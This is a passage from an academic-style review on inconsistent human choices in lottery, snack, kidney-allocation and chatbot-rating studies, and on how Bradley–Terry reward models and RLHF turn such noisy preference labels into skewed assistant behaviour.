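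Alós-Ferrer and colleagues began with Agranov and Ortoleva's data, in which nearly all the switching happened on pairs labelled "hard". Agranov and Ortoleva had picked these pairs because people in a pilot study split about evenly on them and took a long time to answer, but the same criteria would also pick out near-ties. The average prizes of the two lotteries differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs and by at most 7.25 in the hard ones, with no pairs in between. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that the label "hard" predicted switching much better than differences in utility did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replied that the label is a crude measure of those differences, so a regression that includes both can't separate their effects.

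The researchers then ran three experiments of their own. In the first, 103 students in Zurich saw 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, at hidden intervals. Thirty of the pairs were new and of intermediate difficulty. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so their measure of how close two lotteries were in utility didn't depend on the repeated answers. All but three students were inconsistent at least once, but in 81% of cases a student chose the same lottery all four times. Students were inconsistent in about 50% of cases on the old hard pairs, 1.5% on the old easy pairs and 16% on the new ones. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between distance in utility and consistency was 0.71.

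That is strong evidence about which pairs tend to produce inconsistent answers, but much weaker evidence about which students will give them. In a regression over all 3,811 combinations of a student and a pair, closeness accounts for only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Four answers measure consistency crudely, and most students were consistent on most pairs, so the figure would probably be low even if closeness were the only cause. Even so, other causes could explain much of the remaining variation.

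The same experiment tested whether the students had been mixing their answers on purpose. After the repeated choices, they saw each pair again and chose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. This let them choose any split they could have produced by switching. They chose a mixture in 945 cases, and it matched the split in their earlier answers in only 15% of those.

An exact match is a strict standard. Someone who aims for an even split by choosing at random each time will give exactly two answers of each kind in only 37.5% of sets of four. But the hypothesis also fails a looser test. If the students had drawn each answer at random with the probabilities they later asked for, about 40% of the splits would have matched, and students would have given the same answer four times in about 25% of cases. They actually did so in 61% of these cases. So most of the time,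 students who wanted a mixture when offered one had not been mixing before. In about half of the 716 cases in which students had contradicted themselves, they turned the mixture down.

People also rarely pay for a coin toss. In another of the experiments, 221 people recruited online saw Agranov and Ortoleva's seven pairs, sometimes with the option of letting a coin decide. They took the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Counting people who paid at least once gives 25% (56 of the 221), close to the 29% of students that Agranov and Ortoleva reported on the same measure. Both teams found that a fair number of people paid at some point, but only in a small share of decisions.

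The main difference is in what people said about their switching. In the coin experiment, 90% of participants noticed that some pairs were repeated, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 described a change of mind and only 10 described hedging. The repeats in this experiment were hidden, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva had asked participants about announced ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that announcing a repeat makes switching look like an option and may lead participants to think the experimenter expects it. An annotator who sees the frank and gentle replies again after two weeks, among hundreds of other pairs, is effectively facing a hidden repeat, so deliberate mixing is probably a minor cause of any switch.

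Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in the brain's computation of value, which is a version of the error reading. But their evidence on closeness does not establish this. Suppose a student sometimes cares most about the largest prize and sometimes about the smallest. A model that assumes one fixed attitude to risk will estimate something in between. It will then rate two lotteries with opposite strengths as nearly equal, even though the student is torn between them.

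Their remaining experiment comes closer to separating the two. 225 people saw each of the 37 pairs twice, once with every prize cut in half, and could always choose a free coin toss. Halving the prizes brings the lotteries closer in value but keeps the balance between their advantages and drawbacks about the same. People chose the coin 5.5% of the time when the prizes were halved and 4.7% when they were not, which suggests that closeness itself has some effect. However, the increase is small, and it concerns coin tosses rather than inconsistent answers. On Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs, people chose the coin more often for the halved easy pairs (8.7%) than for the halved hard ones (6.2%), although the easy pairs were still much further apart in value.

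### When a small gap causes no trouble

Four of Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs show that people don't always waver between options that differ only slightly, so closeness isn't the whole explanation. The percentages are the shares of students who switched at least once in three answers.

| Lottery 1 (tokens) | Lottery 2 (tokens) | Gap in average prize | Hidden repeats | Announced repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
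| 17, 17, 18 or 18 | Always 17 | 0.5 | 6% | Not tested |
| Always 98 | Always 103 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10, 10, 90 or 90 | 32, 45, 45 or 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 12, 14, 16 or 96 | Always 85 | 50.5 | 1% | 6% |

Students did not switch between lotteries with a gap of 5 tokens when one was simply a larger sum of money, but they switched often at a gap of 5.5 tokens when one lottery offered an even chance of 90 and the other protected them against getting only 10. When one option had no drawback, an advantage of just half a token, worth two and a half cents, kept 94% of the students consistent.

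Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same thing in Zurich, where only 4 of 103 students contradicted themselves on the choice between 98 and 103. They accept that this is a problem for models that add independent noise to each option's utility, as Bradley–Terry does, but not for models in which the person's attitude to risk varies. Such variation is a form of what Bhatia and Loomes call preference noise.

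The choice between 98 and 103 resembles the choice between the frank reply and its clumsy copy. People choose consistently between options that differ only slightly, as long as no consideration favors the worse one. This rules out the simplest form of the error explanation, in which an error of constant size disturbs every comparison. It doesn't rule out Shubatt and Yang's version, in which a person has a true ranking but finds it hard to work out when the options involve a trade-off. Comparing 98 with 103 is also very easy arithmetic.

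Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, measured the conflict itself. They gave 109 students in Rome ten pairs of lotteries. Each pair appeared four times at intervals the students were not told about, then three times in a row. The researchers classed a pair as conflicting if the average prize, the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize did not all favour the same lottery. In one conflicting pair, the cautious lottery always paid 10 or 30. The other paid nothing 37.5% of the time but had a slightly higher average prize and twice the chance of paying 30.

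Students switched on 34% of easy pairs and 38% of hard ones when the repeats were hidden, and on 20% and 27% when the repeats came in a row. Students who had switched on a pair when the repeats were hidden were also more likely to switch on it in the later part (34%, compared with 19% for those who hadn't). A near-tie or a lasting conflict would produce that link, but random misclicks would not.

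In Manghi and colleagues' main regression, conflict multiplied the odds of switching by about 2.4, and each extra unit of difference between the average prizes cut the odds by about a fifth. They conclude that conflict matters and closeness in average prize does not, but these results support the first claim better than the second. Only an earlier regression, which left out conflict, showed no visible effect of average prize. They also found that their labels "easy" and "hard" predicted little, but one of their three easy pairs had exactly equal average prizes (a 37.5% chance of 10 against a 12.5% chance of 30).

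Manghi and colleagues go further and suggest that students switched to "try" the lottery with the best chance of the top prize. When they included an interaction between the lottery chosen and conflict, switching was especially likely if a student picked that lottery in a conflicting pair. Part of this pattern may follow from how the paper defines a switch, which is a departure from the student's own first answer. If most students start with the safer lottery, most departures will lead to the riskier one, whatever the reason. Also, only seven of the pairs had no clearly better lottery, so the measure of conflict compares a few pairs with a few others.

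The results of Manghi and colleagues and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are compatible, although their conclusions are opposed. Manghi and colleagues summarise their findings in a small model in which each attribute adds to or subtracts from one total, and people switch when the total is near zero. Conflicting attributes partly cancel, which makes the total small. An analyst who looks only at the total will therefore see two lotteries close to indifference where one who looks at the attributes sees a conflict, and both will correctly predict a lot of switching. Their predictions differ only for pairs with a small gap and no conflict. For these pairs, the choice between 98 and 103 tokens favours conflict, or at least trade-offs, over closeness alone as the explanation.

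### Values that drift

The lottery experiments mostly count how often people switch, but the timing of the switches is also informative. If each answer contains a fresh random error, a person should be as likely to contradict an answer from a minute ago as one from an hour ago. If their values drift, they should contradict older answers more often.

In one experiment, 30 people first stated what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3. They then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice. People picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Neuroscientists reanalysed these choices and found that people were more likely to repeat an earlier choice the more recently they had made it.

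The neuroscientists described the drift with an algorithm called Reval. After every choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same fixed amount. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. A snack that someone had priced at $1.50, then chose twice and rejected once, would end up at $1.68. The revised values predicted the choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted how long people took to answer, although the algorithm had not used response times.

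Reval fitted the choices better when it processed them in the order people had made them than in reverse, which suggests that the snacks' values changed as people chose. If the values had been fixed and people had merely stated them badly, each new choice would have corrected the stated price without changing the value, and the order shouldn't have mattered. When the neuroscientists simulated people with fixed values, the best-fitting adjustment was close to zero.

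The experiment can't show that choosing a snack makes people like it more, because hunger or a new craving for salt would probably last for a few choices and also make neighbouring choices agree. The neuroscientists could reproduce the results with a model in which impressions of a snack carry over from one moment to the next. That explanation resembles the salient-value model of the prognosis annotator, except that the salient value persists from one choice to the next. It is hard to reconcile with a stable preference, but a craving that comes and goes need not be a conflict between values.

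Drift also affects how much we can learn from a record. The Bradley–Terry likelihood treats ten answers as ten independent draws. If an annotator gives all ten in one afternoon, when frankness seems important, the answers are closer to one answer repeated ten times.

In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) trace inconsistency to the natural variability of neurons. They scanned the brains of 33 people who each made 108 choices. In each choice, the person divided tokens between two accounts by picking a point on a line of affordable combinations, such as 10 tokens in one account and 35 in the other. Each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid.

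The researchers looked for inconsistency across different choices rather than exact repeats. They counted sets of choices that no single ranking could produce, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nobody was fully consistent. The median person committed 59 such violations, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people who chose at random. The researchers measured how much a choice contributed by leaving it out and calculating how far the overall inconsistency fell.

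Three brain regions were more active when a choice was more severely inconsistent, and also when the chosen combination was worth more to the person. Activity in the visual cortex was not linked to inconsistency. Kurtz-David and colleagues infer that inconsistent choices arise in the regions where the brain computes value, because the computation varies. This fits the random error explanation and makes misreading and misclicking less plausible as the main cause.

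The brain data don't explain why the computed values vary. If a person starts to care more about safety than about a large prize, that change must also occur in the brain, probably in regions that compute value. One of the three regions, the anterior cingulate cortex, also responds to difficult choices, so its activity may partly reflect difficulty. In the snack data, people reproduced recent answers more easily than old ones. Neural noise that starts afresh with every choice would not produce this pattern, so at least some of the variation must last longer than a single decision.

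### Kidney patients

Of these people, only the 57 students who divided money had to weigh one moral consideration against another. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task as Keswani and colleagues' later kidney-allocation study. They asked participants to complete ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, with the patients' positions or the order of their features shuffled.

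Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin for twenty answers would average about 59%. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three that divided people. The table compares a pair of each kind.

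| | Agreed pair: A | Agreed pair: B | Disputed pair: A | Disputed pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of answers | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Average stability | 99.0% | | 85.8% | |

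In both pairs, the patients differ on all five features, so the amount of information can't explain the difference in stability. In the agreed pair, almost everything favours patient A. In the disputed pair, A would gain more years and has more dependants, while B has waited longer and could work more afterwards.

Carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistent choices well either. Participants in Study Two saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they changed fewer than 2% of their answers on any repeated pair. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, whereas inattentive people would more likely answer quickly. On one disputed pair, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

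Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether instability rose with difficulty. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, added up the weights for each patient's features, and called a choice difficult if the two totals were close. They never asked people how hard a choice felt. On the disputed pairs, people were more stable when the totals were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The test is slightly circular because the repeated answers were among those used to fit the weights, so splitting answers evenly between two patients pulls their totals together. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating attitudes to risk from separate pairs.

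Both readings predict this result. On the error reading, the person has settled weights and the totals are nearly equal, so a small error can reverse the choice. On the conflict reading, the person has never decided how many years of life are worth two more years on the waiting list, and a model that assumes fixed weights produces close totals because it averages that person's changing answers. Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that people may be indifferent between some patients. Giving one patient an extra year of life and asking again would help to separate indifference from conflict, but the researchers kept the features of the repeated pairs fixed.

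Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On each disputed pair, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while a few split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs. Judging by their answers, many people may therefore have no difficulty with a pair that divides the population.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions by the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time. These figures aren't a fair comparison of consistency within and between people, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had far more data. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly,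 models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency between sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to so few answers.

The figures could be higher or lower in other groups. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who had given at least 300 answers, 19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two, and these were presumably the more diligent ones. Their answers also had no effect on who received a kidney. In Study One, which described patients with only four features, stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was higher, between 89.7% and 95.3%, but only one of those pairs divided people much.

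### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People can also answer inconsistently because they have no opinion, which is different from both error around a stable preference and value conflict. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions on different occasions, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Such answers, called non-attitudes, provide no evidence of what the person values.

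The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preference and form one on the spot. This is why they may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. These constructed preferences are still informative, because they can be sincere and reflect things the person cares about.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both random error and value conflict in data from AI training. They searched PRISM for cases in which the same annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of 683 such cases, or 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 240 of 673, or 36%.

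The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency. It covers seven pairs of similar requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs one request was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. In the most extreme case, two requests used different technical wording to ask for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

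To classify the inconsistency, the researchers took 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one annotator scored at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and 4 (9%) as measurement failures, such as not reading the reply. In the remaining case, which they called a genuine but not yet settled preference, an annotator gave 63 and then 85 to an AI's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

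These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in training data, because the researchers selected only inconsistent answers. They also assigned the categories by judgment, calling an inconsistency a non-attitude if they saw nothing in the exchange that could support a real preference, and a constructed preference if they saw several reasonable standards an annotator might apply. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but that follows almost directly from how they sorted the cases. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

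Even so, the sorting suggests a rough limit on how many of these inconsistencies value conflict could explain. It could explain some of the 14 constructed preferences or the single unsettled one, but it is unlikely to explain inconsistent scores for a greeting. If Ghafouri and colleagues judged correctly, conflict accounts for at most about a third of the inconsistencies, and perhaps much less, because a change of wording can also alter a constructed preference. The share might be far higher for exchanges like the one about the cancer prognosis, since most of the inconsistencies on value-laden content were classed as constructed preferences.

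Inattention probably isn't the main explanation for the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily avoid it by recruiting different people.

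PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, however, while reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons. An annotator who feels strict one day and scores every reply 20 points lower will look inconsistent in PRISM but will still pick the same reply from any pair. Another annotator might score two replies 71 and 70 one week, then 70 and 71 the next. Ghafouri and colleagues would count these ratings as consistent, even though the annotator's choice between the replies has reversed.

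## What does a reward model learn under each reading?

The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on how often each reply wins, so extra labels on a pair of replies can only bring the estimated win rate closer to the annotator's real one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that if some set of scores reproduces every choice probability behind a dataset, training on enough comparisons recovers those probabilities. If no such scores exist, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Whether a choice probability also shows which reply is better depends on why the annotator's answers varied.

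### When errors average out

On the error reading, the frank reply has a true lead d over the gentle one, and the person picks it when d plus that day's error is above zero. If d is positive and the errors are symmetric around zero, an error large enough to reverse the choice happens less than half the time, so the frank reply is more likely to win each comparison. As labels accumulate, its share of wins settles above 50%, and the reward model correctly scores it higher.

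If the better reply wins 60% of the time, a single label identifies it with probability 60%. The majority of 11 labels identifies it 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels 98% of the time. If the errors also follow the logistic curve, the fitted gap converges to d, so the labels can be used to estimate how much better the reply is as well as which reply is better.

Independence mostly affects how fast this happens. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard correction for related answers, which divides the number of answers by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each related group and ρ is the correlation within it. The paper applies the correction to workers who share the same conditions, but it works equally well for one person's sessions. If the prognosis annotator judges the pair ten times in each of ten sessions, and answers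 within a session have a correlation of 0.5, the hundred answers carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. More sessions would still lead to the right result, as long as the annotator's moods vary evenly around the true lead.

A lopsided error is worse because it changes the result that the labels converge on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that it happens in preference labelling. Suppose the two prognosis replies are equal, a fifth of the answers come from strained days, and strain makes the gentle reply 15 percentage points more likely to win. The gentle reply's overall share rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted gap settles at 0.12 in its favour instead of zero. Collecting ten times as many labels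 under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

### When values take turns

This example of the conflict reading uses the salient-value model again, with different numbers. The frank reply scores 2 points higher on honesty, which is salient 60% of the time. The gentle reply scores 4 points higher on kindness, which is salient the other 40%.

| Salient value | Share of occasions | Frank reply's lead | Chance of choosing frank | Contribution to the total |
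|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 60% | 2 | 88.1% | 52.8% |
| Kindness | 40% | −4 | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Overall, the annotator picks the frank reply 53.6% of the time, so its fitted lead is ln(0.536/0.464), or 0.14. But the average of the two leads, weighted by how often each value is salient, is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which puts the gentle reply ahead.

More labels make this worse in one respect. Ten answers are too few to be confident that the frank reply is ahead. With ten thousand, the standard error is 0.02 and the fitted lead is about seven standard errors above zero, so a developer would be nearly certain that the frank reply is ahead, even though the weighted average puts it behind.

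The discrepancy arises because each answer counts once, however strongly the annotator feels. If kindness favoured the gentle reply by 40 points instead of 4, the annotator would choose the frank reply 52.8% of the time instead of 53.6%. The frank reply's fitted lead would fall only from 0.14 to 0.11, while the weighted average would fall from −0.4 to −14.8. Nearly all of the drop in frank choices would come from the few cases where the annotator had chosen the frank reply by mistake while kindness was salient.

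The fitted lead is much more sensitive to how often each value comes to mind. If honesty were salient 55% of the time instead of 60%, the frank reply would win just under half the comparisons and the fitted lead would turn negative. A slightly different batch of work, such as a morning of questions about medical misinformation, could easily cause a change of that size.

The weighted average of −0.4 conflicts with the fitted lead even if important values come to mind more often, as Tversky's elimination by aspects roughly assumes. The average already treats frequency as a measure of importance, since it uses the 60% and 40% as weights. The conflict remains because how much a value matters in general is different from how much is at stake for it in a particular comparison.

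### Does the weighted average mean anything?

A defender of incommensurability should object to the −0.4, because subtracting points of kindness from points of honesty requires an exchange rate between them. Wang argues that any single reward function that sums weighted objectives presupposes complete preferences. He adds that a group of ethicists could agree completely about which values matter and also agree that no one set of precise weights is correct.

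This objection applies to the numbers in the example. The 2 and the 4 come from how reliably the annotator answers when each value is salient, 88.1% of the time for honesty and 98.2% for kindness. Reliability is a poor guide to how much a choice matters. Most people could almost always pick the more polite of two thank-you notes, but few would care much which one was sent. If we decide that a point of kindness should count for only half a point of honesty, the average becomes 1.2 − 0.8, or +0.4, and the frank reply is now ahead.

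We can also let the weights vary instead of fixing them. If honesty gets weight w and kindness gets 1 − w, the frank reply's lead is 2w − 4(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above two thirds. An annotator who regards every weight from 0.5 to 0.8 as reasonable has no preference between the replies, because some of those weights favor the frank reply and others favor the alternative. The fitted lead therefore has no correct sign.

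This objection undermines the claim that the reward model ranked the replies in the wrong order, but it doesn't justify that order. If the replies really are incommensurable, any ranking of them is a mistake. The reward model still scores the frank reply 0.14 higher, and further training will act on that score.

The objection is also weaker when one value has much more at stake than the other. If kindness favours the gentle reply by 40 points, the frank reply is better overall only if honesty gets more than 95% of the weight. An annotator with only a rough idea of how to weigh honesty against kindness could rule out such a high weight, and would readily judge the gentle reply better on reflection. The fitted lead would still be 0.11 in favour of the frank reply. So someone who doubts that values have precise exchange rates can still accept that the more frequently chosen reply is sometimes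 the worse one.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the general theory behind this example. They call any information that affects an annotator's answer but doesn't reach the reward model "hidden context". In their main illustration, which involves different people, most students using a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would slightly rather not read about grants for poor students, while a minority need that information badly. A chatbot trained on comparisons from all of them learns to leave it out. But the definition also covers one person whose answers depend on the day of the week, and it applies equally to a value that is salient today and not tomorrow.

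They proved that when annotators compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted scores put the options in order of their Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule, and here an option's count is its average probability of winning against the others. This is because, at the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so the options with the highest scores must be the ones that win most often.

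The order of two replies can therefore depend on a third. Suppose the annotator makes no slips, honesty is salient 60% of the time, and the comparisons include the evasive reply, which is barely kinder than the frank one. When honesty is salient, the annotator ranks frank first, then gentle, then evasive. When kindness is salient, the order is gentle, evasive, frank.

| Reply | Wins against frank | Wins against gentle | Wins against evasive | Average |
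|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle reply now gets the highest score, although it loses to the frank one when the annotator compares them directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with a formula in which an option's Borda count is its average percentile rank over the hidden contexts. Under kindness, the frank reply falls from first place to last, and including the evasive reply makes that fall larger. The other replies therefore provide a crude measure of what is at stake. The measure is crude because it depends on which replies the developers happened to include, and because a reply in last place gets the same rank whether it is slightly tactless or devastating.

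They also proved that the fitted scores recover the true order if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each option's value, drawn from the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. This result matches the error reading. Thurstone's Case V is an example of a model that meets these conditions.

The requirement that the noise be the same in every comparison fails if people waver mainly over trade-offs, as they did in the repeated-choice experiments. That can cause trouble even if the annotator has a definite ranking. Suppose the true values are 0.6 for the gentle reply, 0.5 for the frank one and 0 for its clumsy copy. The annotator's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 when comparing the two frank versions, which is easy, and 2 when comparing either of them with the gentle reply, which is hard. The annotator then prefers gentle to frank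 52% of the time, gentle to the clumsy copy 62%, and frank to the clumsy copy 99%.

In every pair, the annotator chooses the truly better reply more than half the time. Yet the frank reply wins 74% of its comparisons on average and the gentle one only 57%, because the frank reply is also compared with a weaker version of itself. The frank reply therefore gets the higher score, and the fitted model predicts that the annotator will choose it over the gentle one about 63% of the time. The real figure is 48%. If the errors are symmetric, unlimited labels show which reply is better in each pair, but a single set of scores fitted to those labels can still rank the replies in the wrong order.

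Siththaranjan and colleagues show that under value conflict, no method can always recover the order of the options' average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, if neither person makes slips, someone who values the gentle reply 4 points more when judging by kindness produces the same record as someone who values it 40 points more.

They also trained reward models on a real dataset in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. None of these annotators had to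 weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, since the instructions told them which standard to use. But the experiment shows the effect of training a reward model on labels that sometimes reflect one value and sometimes another, without information about which value each label reflects.

### A wrong order with unlimited data

Later work has found similar failures where the right answer isn't in dispute. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) studies how to rank robot control programs, whose performance engineers can measure directly. It constructs a case with three programs. The first two score 1 if they complete the task and 0 otherwise, and they succeed 30% and 70% of the time. The third always completes most of the task, scoring 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average scores are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85.

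If an evaluator compares the programs run by run and always prefers the higher score, the 70% program beats the steady one 70% of the time, because a full success scores 1. It wins by 0.15 on average and loses by 0.85. Bradley–Terry uses only wins and losses, not their size, so it ranks the 70% program first. Badithela and colleagues found that adding comparisons made the method more confident in this wrong order, even when they allowed for sampling error.

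The problem in this example is that the difference between the two programs is skewed. It averages −0.15, even though it is positive more often than not. The runs are independent, so the independence assumption holds. The prognosis example has the same structure, with frequent small gains from frankness and occasional large losses. Engineers can discover the mistake in the robot example by looking up the robot's score, but there is no similar record of how much an annotator's kindness was worth.

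Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that this kind of training can damage even a model that starts out accurate. Their language model assigned a probability to each of twelve possible outcomes of a robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle, and they could calculate the true probabilities by simulation. They then trained the model on comparisons from an automatic judge, which correctly identified which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation under those conditions. An outcome that never happens can still win many comparisons if it is close to outcomes that do.

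More comparisons didn't help, because training converged to the result the researchers had calculated beforehand. But training on the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. Comparisons affected by hidden context may therefore contain more usable information than Bradley–Terry extracts, if one knows how the context produces the answers. One can know this exactly for a robot simulator, but for a person moving between honesty and kindness, one would need a correct model of how the salient value determines each choice.

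Shi and colleagues also found a limit to the Borda result. They drew most of the outcomes to compare from the model's own predictions, so some pairs came up far more often than others, and the fitted order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. Developers of assistants usually have the language model they are training write the replies that annotators compare, so the score of the frank reply may depend on what the model tends to write as well as on how often the annotator cares about honesty.

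### From a small lead to a one-sided assistant

A fitted lead of 0.14 corresponds to a 53.6% predicted chance that the annotator will choose the frank reply. The next stage of training can turn this small lead into a consistent choice, because it maximises the score. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reply that 51% of people prefer. It gets a slightly higher score than its rival, and an assistant trained only to maximise the score will give it every time. The same holds if one person chooses the reply 51% of the time.

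In practice, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's behaviour departs from that of the starting model. Call the strength of this penalty λ. For the ideal result of such training, the odds of one reply against another are

new odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / λ).

The table applies this to the fitted lead of 0.14. It shows how often the trained assistant would give the frank reply, as a share of the times it gives either of the two.

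| Penalty strength λ | Starting model gives frank 50% | Starting model gives frank 10% | Starting model gives frank 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6% | 11.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 80.7% | 31.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 94.6% | 66.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant is frank nearly all the time, even though the annotator was nearly evenly divided. A strong penalty prevents this, but only by keeping the assistant close to the starting model, which has nothing to do with the annotator. Xiao and colleagues point out that the assistant's proportions match those implied by the reward model only if λ is 1 and the starting model was equally likely to give either reply. In the two small language models they checked, the starting probabilities for a pair of replies were usually very uneven. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because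 any particular long reply depends on many word choices and is therefore improbable.

The size of the fitted lead matters here as well as its sign. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. So when a developer adjusts λ until the assistant behaves well overall, that one setting also determines how strongly every small lead affects the assistant, whether the lead came from a near-tie over phrasing or a conflict about telling patients the truth.

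Some developers skip this training and instead have the model write several replies, then show the user the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats this as another way of shifting the starting model toward high-scoring replies. Here the size of the lead makes no difference. If the model is equally likely to write a frank or a gentle reply and writes four, the user sees a gentle one only when all four are gentle. The assistant is therefore frank 94% of the time, even if the lead is only 0.0001. The paper also finds that the shift depends on how divided the starting model was, so a model that almost always writes one kind of reply changes little.

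On the error reading, this amplification is desirable. If the frank reply really is slightly better, the patient should always get it, and the assistant should not reproduce the annotator's mistakes in 46.4% of conversations. On the conflict reading, the assistant ignores a value that decided nearly half of the annotator's answers. Being frank with 53.6% of patients would preserve the record of that conflict, but the annotator might object to a lottery and prefer a third reply that respects both values.

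### Simulated people who must choose

Flanigan and Si tried to measure how much harm forced choices do when a person is torn or indifferent. In their simulations, a rule must choose one of five candidates, each described by five features with values between 0 and 1. A simulated person has a weight for each feature, and a learner estimates these weights from the person's answers to pairwise comparisons. The learner assumes every answer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and it selects comparisons to be as informative as possible. They repeated this for 40 randomly drawn sets of weights.

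When the simulated person has a clear preference, they answer as the learner expects. When they are in a latent state of conflict or indifference, they still have to choose. They may toss a coin, answer lexicographically by using the most important feature on which the candidates differ, or pick the candidate more like themselves, as someone allocating kidneys might favour a patient of their own age.

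All three habits distort the learned weights. The total error was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, which is equivalent to moving that share of the total weight onto the wrong features. The error was negligible when the simulated person followed the learner's model of choice on every question. When the simulated person went by their most important feature, the learner overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of the 40 runs. Favouring similar candidates pulled the weights toward the person's own characteristics in 35 of the 40. Tossing a coin caused neither bias, but the weights were still badly estimated.

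The effect on decisions was much smaller, at least on average. Flanigan and Si measured regret, which is how much worse the learned rule's choice is than the best candidate, judged by the person's true weights. They expressed it as a share of the range between the best and worst candidates.

| How the person settles a hard choice | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
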